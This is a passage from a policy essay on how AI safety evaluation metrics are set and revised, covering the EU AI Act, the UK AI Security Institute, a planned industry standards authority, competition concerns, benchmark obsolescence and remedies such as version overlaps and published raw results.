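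Article 55 requires developers to evaluate general-purpose models with systemic risk using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". No European standard yet provides such a protocol, so developers can rely on the EU's Code of Practice in the meantime. Companies that sign it commit to highly rigorous, state-of-the-art scientific evaluations, and usually to letting independent evaluators test the model too. They can use methods such as question sets, red teaming, simulations and studies of how much a model helps people do harm.

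A "state of the art" requirement changes as the field does. A company would struggle to defend a 2025 test after evaluators had abandoned it, so the wording protects well against lock-in. It does little to make results comparable, because two companies can both meet it with tests that share no questions.

### Technical institutes

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested frontier models for three years, and it wants to help write best practice rather than mandate requirements. AISI argues that capabilities have outpaced several risk management practices, and that risks now emerge earlier, while a model is still in development. An institute without enforcement powers can revise its advice as soon as it learns something new, and can discuss unfinished ideas with developers without those ideas becoming law.

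But the same institute depends on the goodwill of the companies whose models it tests and of a foreign government. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* recounts reports from September that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until after a US review. In October the minister for AI confirmed that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Gemini 4 Argon. He added that anyone who relies on another country's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". If Britain adopted a metric that required testing before release, a change in US policy could leave gaps in the results.

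Technical bodies can work quickly, at least on voluntary guidance, which is easier to agree on than binding rules. In the United States, NIST held a workshop on AI incidents in May 2026 and published ten voluntary practices with the NSA and CISA five months later, in October, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

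In July 2026, Google DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis called for a US-led body that would vet frontier models before release and slow the industry down if necessary (Constantin, 2026, *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI*). He based the idea on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves.

Press reports conflict on whether the resulting standards body has launched, but the companies' own statements show only that they plan one. OpenAI said on 15 September that it was working on the body with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Later that month, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* cited unnamed people who said the three companies would go ahead without government oversight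 and hoped to launch by the end of 2026 or early 2027. None of the three appears to have announced a launch by early December.

Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, reports that the three companies' proposed authority, whose name is tentative, would set standards for testing models before release, reporting incidents and certifying outside auditors. The companies first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. Nobody has explained how the authority would enforce its rules.

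Without that oversight, the comparison with FINRA is weak. American law requires most brokerage firms that deal with the public to join FINRA, and a firm that FINRA expels can lose its business. A federal agency also has to approve most of FINRA's rule changes. An AI developer that disliked the new authority's metric could apparently leave.

The authority's great advantage would be its founders' knowledge of how their models work, which tests have stopped being informative and what the logs contain. It is less certain that they would share this with outsiders. In September Sam Altman promised "employee-like access", and in November OpenAI admitted staff from four organisations as "embedded assessors". Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, the founder of a safety research group, as saying that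 only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet.

The new authority could write those standards, but its founders would then be setting the terms for their own inspection by outsiders. An industry body may also be slow. Google's 2023 joint announcement, *Frontier Model Forum*, listed evaluations and benchmarks among the Forum's purposes, but the Forum's draft scale for rating jailbreaks came out more than three years later.

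### The competition concern

Rules that the largest developers write could also keep smaller developers out of the market. Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, said in September that he is suspicious when companies ask for both regulation and an exemption from antitrust law. He said they want "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge". The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* notes that he was giving a personal opinion and named no company.

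Ferguson was responding to a debate about slowing AI development, a much bigger step than agreeing on a formula. Dario Amodei of Anthropic had asked for a "narrow waiver" so that rivals could discuss safety, while OpenAI's chief lobbyist saw no need for one. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes the companies' request as a broad exemption.

The concern still applies to metrics, because a test costs a small company as much as a large one. If a required evaluation costs $2 million per release, each release would take 0.02% of yearly revenue for a developer that earns $10 billion and 10% for a start-up that earns $20 million. But a common label like the one Wasi and colleagues propose could save small firms paperwork. The net effect on small firms depends on whether the metric replaces existing tests or adds to them. A government could reduce the burden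 by paying for small developers' tests.

The choice of what to measure can also favour incumbents. Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026) describes a paper by the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), an American civil liberties group, that warns of capture and "regulatory moats". It also notes that industry proposals mostly target catastrophic risk and may miss harms to civil rights. CDT's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that badly designed outside assessment could protect AI companies more than people.

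The White House Accord of September gives the largest developers another forum for agreeing on standards. The six companies that signed it "will meet regularly to establish standards and best practices", according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #83*. The accord is voluntary but leaves open the possibility of turning its steps into law. If that happened, a standard the six companies had drafted for themselves would have an advantage over any alternative.

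### How a weak measure stays in force

Suppose a government requires every developer to publish its failure rate on 1,000 set prompts. Lock-in could follow in four steps.

1. Companies build around the measure. They write software to run the test, hire people to check the answers, put the rate into contracts and promise their boards that it will fall.
2. Developers train for it. At first the rates range from 2% to 20%, which is informative. Two years later they all lie between 0.1% and 0.3%. On 1,000 prompts that is the difference between one failure and three, which is easily due to chance. Attackers who write their own prompts may succeed as often as before.
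3. Some companies now want to keep it. The developer with the best rate has an advertisement to lose, and the auditors who sell the test have customers to lose. A better test might cost each developer another $4 million, while its benefits would go mostly to the public.
4. Changing the rule takes longer than wearing it out. The government has to draft a replacement, consult on it and adopt it, and the companies from step 3 will take part in the consultation. Other laws may cite the old measure by then.

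The European Union's old laboratory test for cars also became less accurate over time, although the official emissions figure kept the same name and formula. Carmakers had to meet emission targets on a fixed driving cycle, and they became very good at that cycle. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, estimated that cars' real carbon dioxide emissions exceeded the official figures by about 9% in 2001 and 42% in 2015. The EU began to phase in a new test only in September 2017.

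### How fast measures wear out

AI benchmarks can become obsolete faster than that. In July 2025, Epoch AI launched FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of 50 research-level mathematics problems. The best model at the time solved about 5% of them. In September 2026, 14 months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%.

The two scores come from different versions, because Epoch corrected the problems in June 2026 and cut the set to 43. Across all tiers of FrontierMath, 42% of the problems contained errors. Even if Tier 4 had the same share of faulty problems, and the best model at launch had answered all of them correctly, its true score would have been at most 47%. Most of the rise therefore reflects better models.

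OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems, in August 2024 and abandoned it in February 2026 after finding that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. OpenAI had also audited 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 82 of them (59.4%) had tests that rejected correct solutions. Those 82 problems make up 16% of the benchmark, so a model could have lost that share of the marks even if it solved every problem correctly. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, then withdrew that recommendation in July.

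Rule-making has moved more slowly:

| Process | Time |
|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro, from OpenAI's recommendation to its withdrawal | 5 months |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, from about 5% to 97.6% | 14 months |
| SWE-bench Verified, from release to abandonment | 18 months |
| California's disengagement rule, from first draft of the change to adoption | 20 months |
| AI Act standards, from the Commission's request to the first draft open for public comment | 29 months |

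The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for the AI Act standards in May 2023 and wanted them by the end of April 2025. The first draft to reach public comment, on quality management, was released in October 2025, 29 months after the request. Part of the delay is understandable, since the Act wasn't final until 2024 and the committees work by consensus. But if a committee had started drafting a metric around SWE-bench Verified the day OpenAI released it and taken just as long, the draft would have come out almost a year after OpenAI abandoned the benchmark.

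These are tests of ability, and tests of safeguards may not reach their ceiling as soon. A formula can also outlast the questions it is used to score. "Share of problems solved" works as well in 2026 as it did in 2024. Lawmakers therefore have good reason to write the slow-changing parts into law, such as how to treat partial answers and missing cases, and to leave the question set to a body that can replace it within months. According to The Indian Express' *Google Deepmind’s Hassabis calls AI hacks ‘early warning shots’*, Hassabis wants something similar at the international level, with certification that "can quickly change depending on where the technology goes".

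### Ways to revise a measure

Every revision costs some of the comparability over time that makes America's workplace injury rate useful.

An expiry date shifts the advantage from those who want to keep a measure to those who want to drop it, because the measure ends unless someone renews it. But a measure can also lapse for reasons unrelated to its merits. An American law that protected companies that shared information about cyber threats was due to expire on 30 September 2025. It lapsed during a government shutdown, and Congress restored it about six weeks later. If a safety metric lapsed like this, there would be a gap in the data, and a company with bad results might choose that time to release a model. A legislature can limit the damage by letting only the definition expire and keeping the duty to publish raw counts.

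**Version numbers with an overlap**, meaning some results are available under both the old and new definitions, keep the two series connected. When the EU introduced a new emissions test for cars, officials converted its results into equivalents under the old test until 2020, so that the existing emission targets could still be applied. METR also created a small overlap in its time horizons by publishing Claude Opus 4.5's result on both its old and new task sets.

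Conversion works only if different systems respond similarly to the change. Suppose a regulator runs two tests side by side for a year:

| | Failure rate on the old test | Failure rate on the new test |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2% | 6% |
| Model B | 4% | 8% |

Model A's failure rate triples on the new test, and model B's doubles. An older model that failed 3% of the old test might therefore fail 6% to 9% of the new one, and if its developer has withdrawn it, nobody can check. Running both tests during the year of overlap also doubles testing costs, which will be hardest on small developers.

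It is harder to train a model to do well on several measures than on one, particularly if the measures push in opposite directions, as China's minimum and maximum refusal rates do. A regulator that reports five measures and replaces one each year can still compare four of them from one year to the next. After three years, only two of the original five remain. The regulator also has to avoid averaging the measures into a single index, because each replacement would change what the index means. Without an index, buyers get no simple ranking, and each company will advertise the measure on which it does best.

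Publishing raw results preserves comparability better than the other remedies because readers can apply a new formula to old tests, just as they can recalculate two developers' rates under one rule. If the law counts only full compliance in 2027 and adds partial compliance in 2029, an unchanged model's published rate could jump from 1% to 5%. With the verdict on each prompt, readers can recalculate the 2027 rate as 5% and see that the increase came from the new definition.

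Recalculating old results under a revised definition can't recover what the evaluator never recorded. A test with one attempt per prompt won't show how the model would have behaved over 50 attempts, and recalculation can't add a hazard the test didn't cover. Where prompts or answers have to stay secret, a regulator or technical institute would need lasting legal access to the transcripts so it could hold them and run the recalculation itself.

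Amending a definition through guidance is the quickest remedy that still has some legal weight. The European Commission can change which computing work counts towards its threshold without reopening the AI Act. But guidance gets less public scrutiny than legislation, and the companies with the most lawyers are likely to respond to every draft. Guidance can also make results from different years incomparable without anyone noticing, because the metric keeps its name when its definition changes. A regulator that amends by guidance should date each version, require companies to cite the version beside each figure, and recalculate at least the previous year's results under the new rule.
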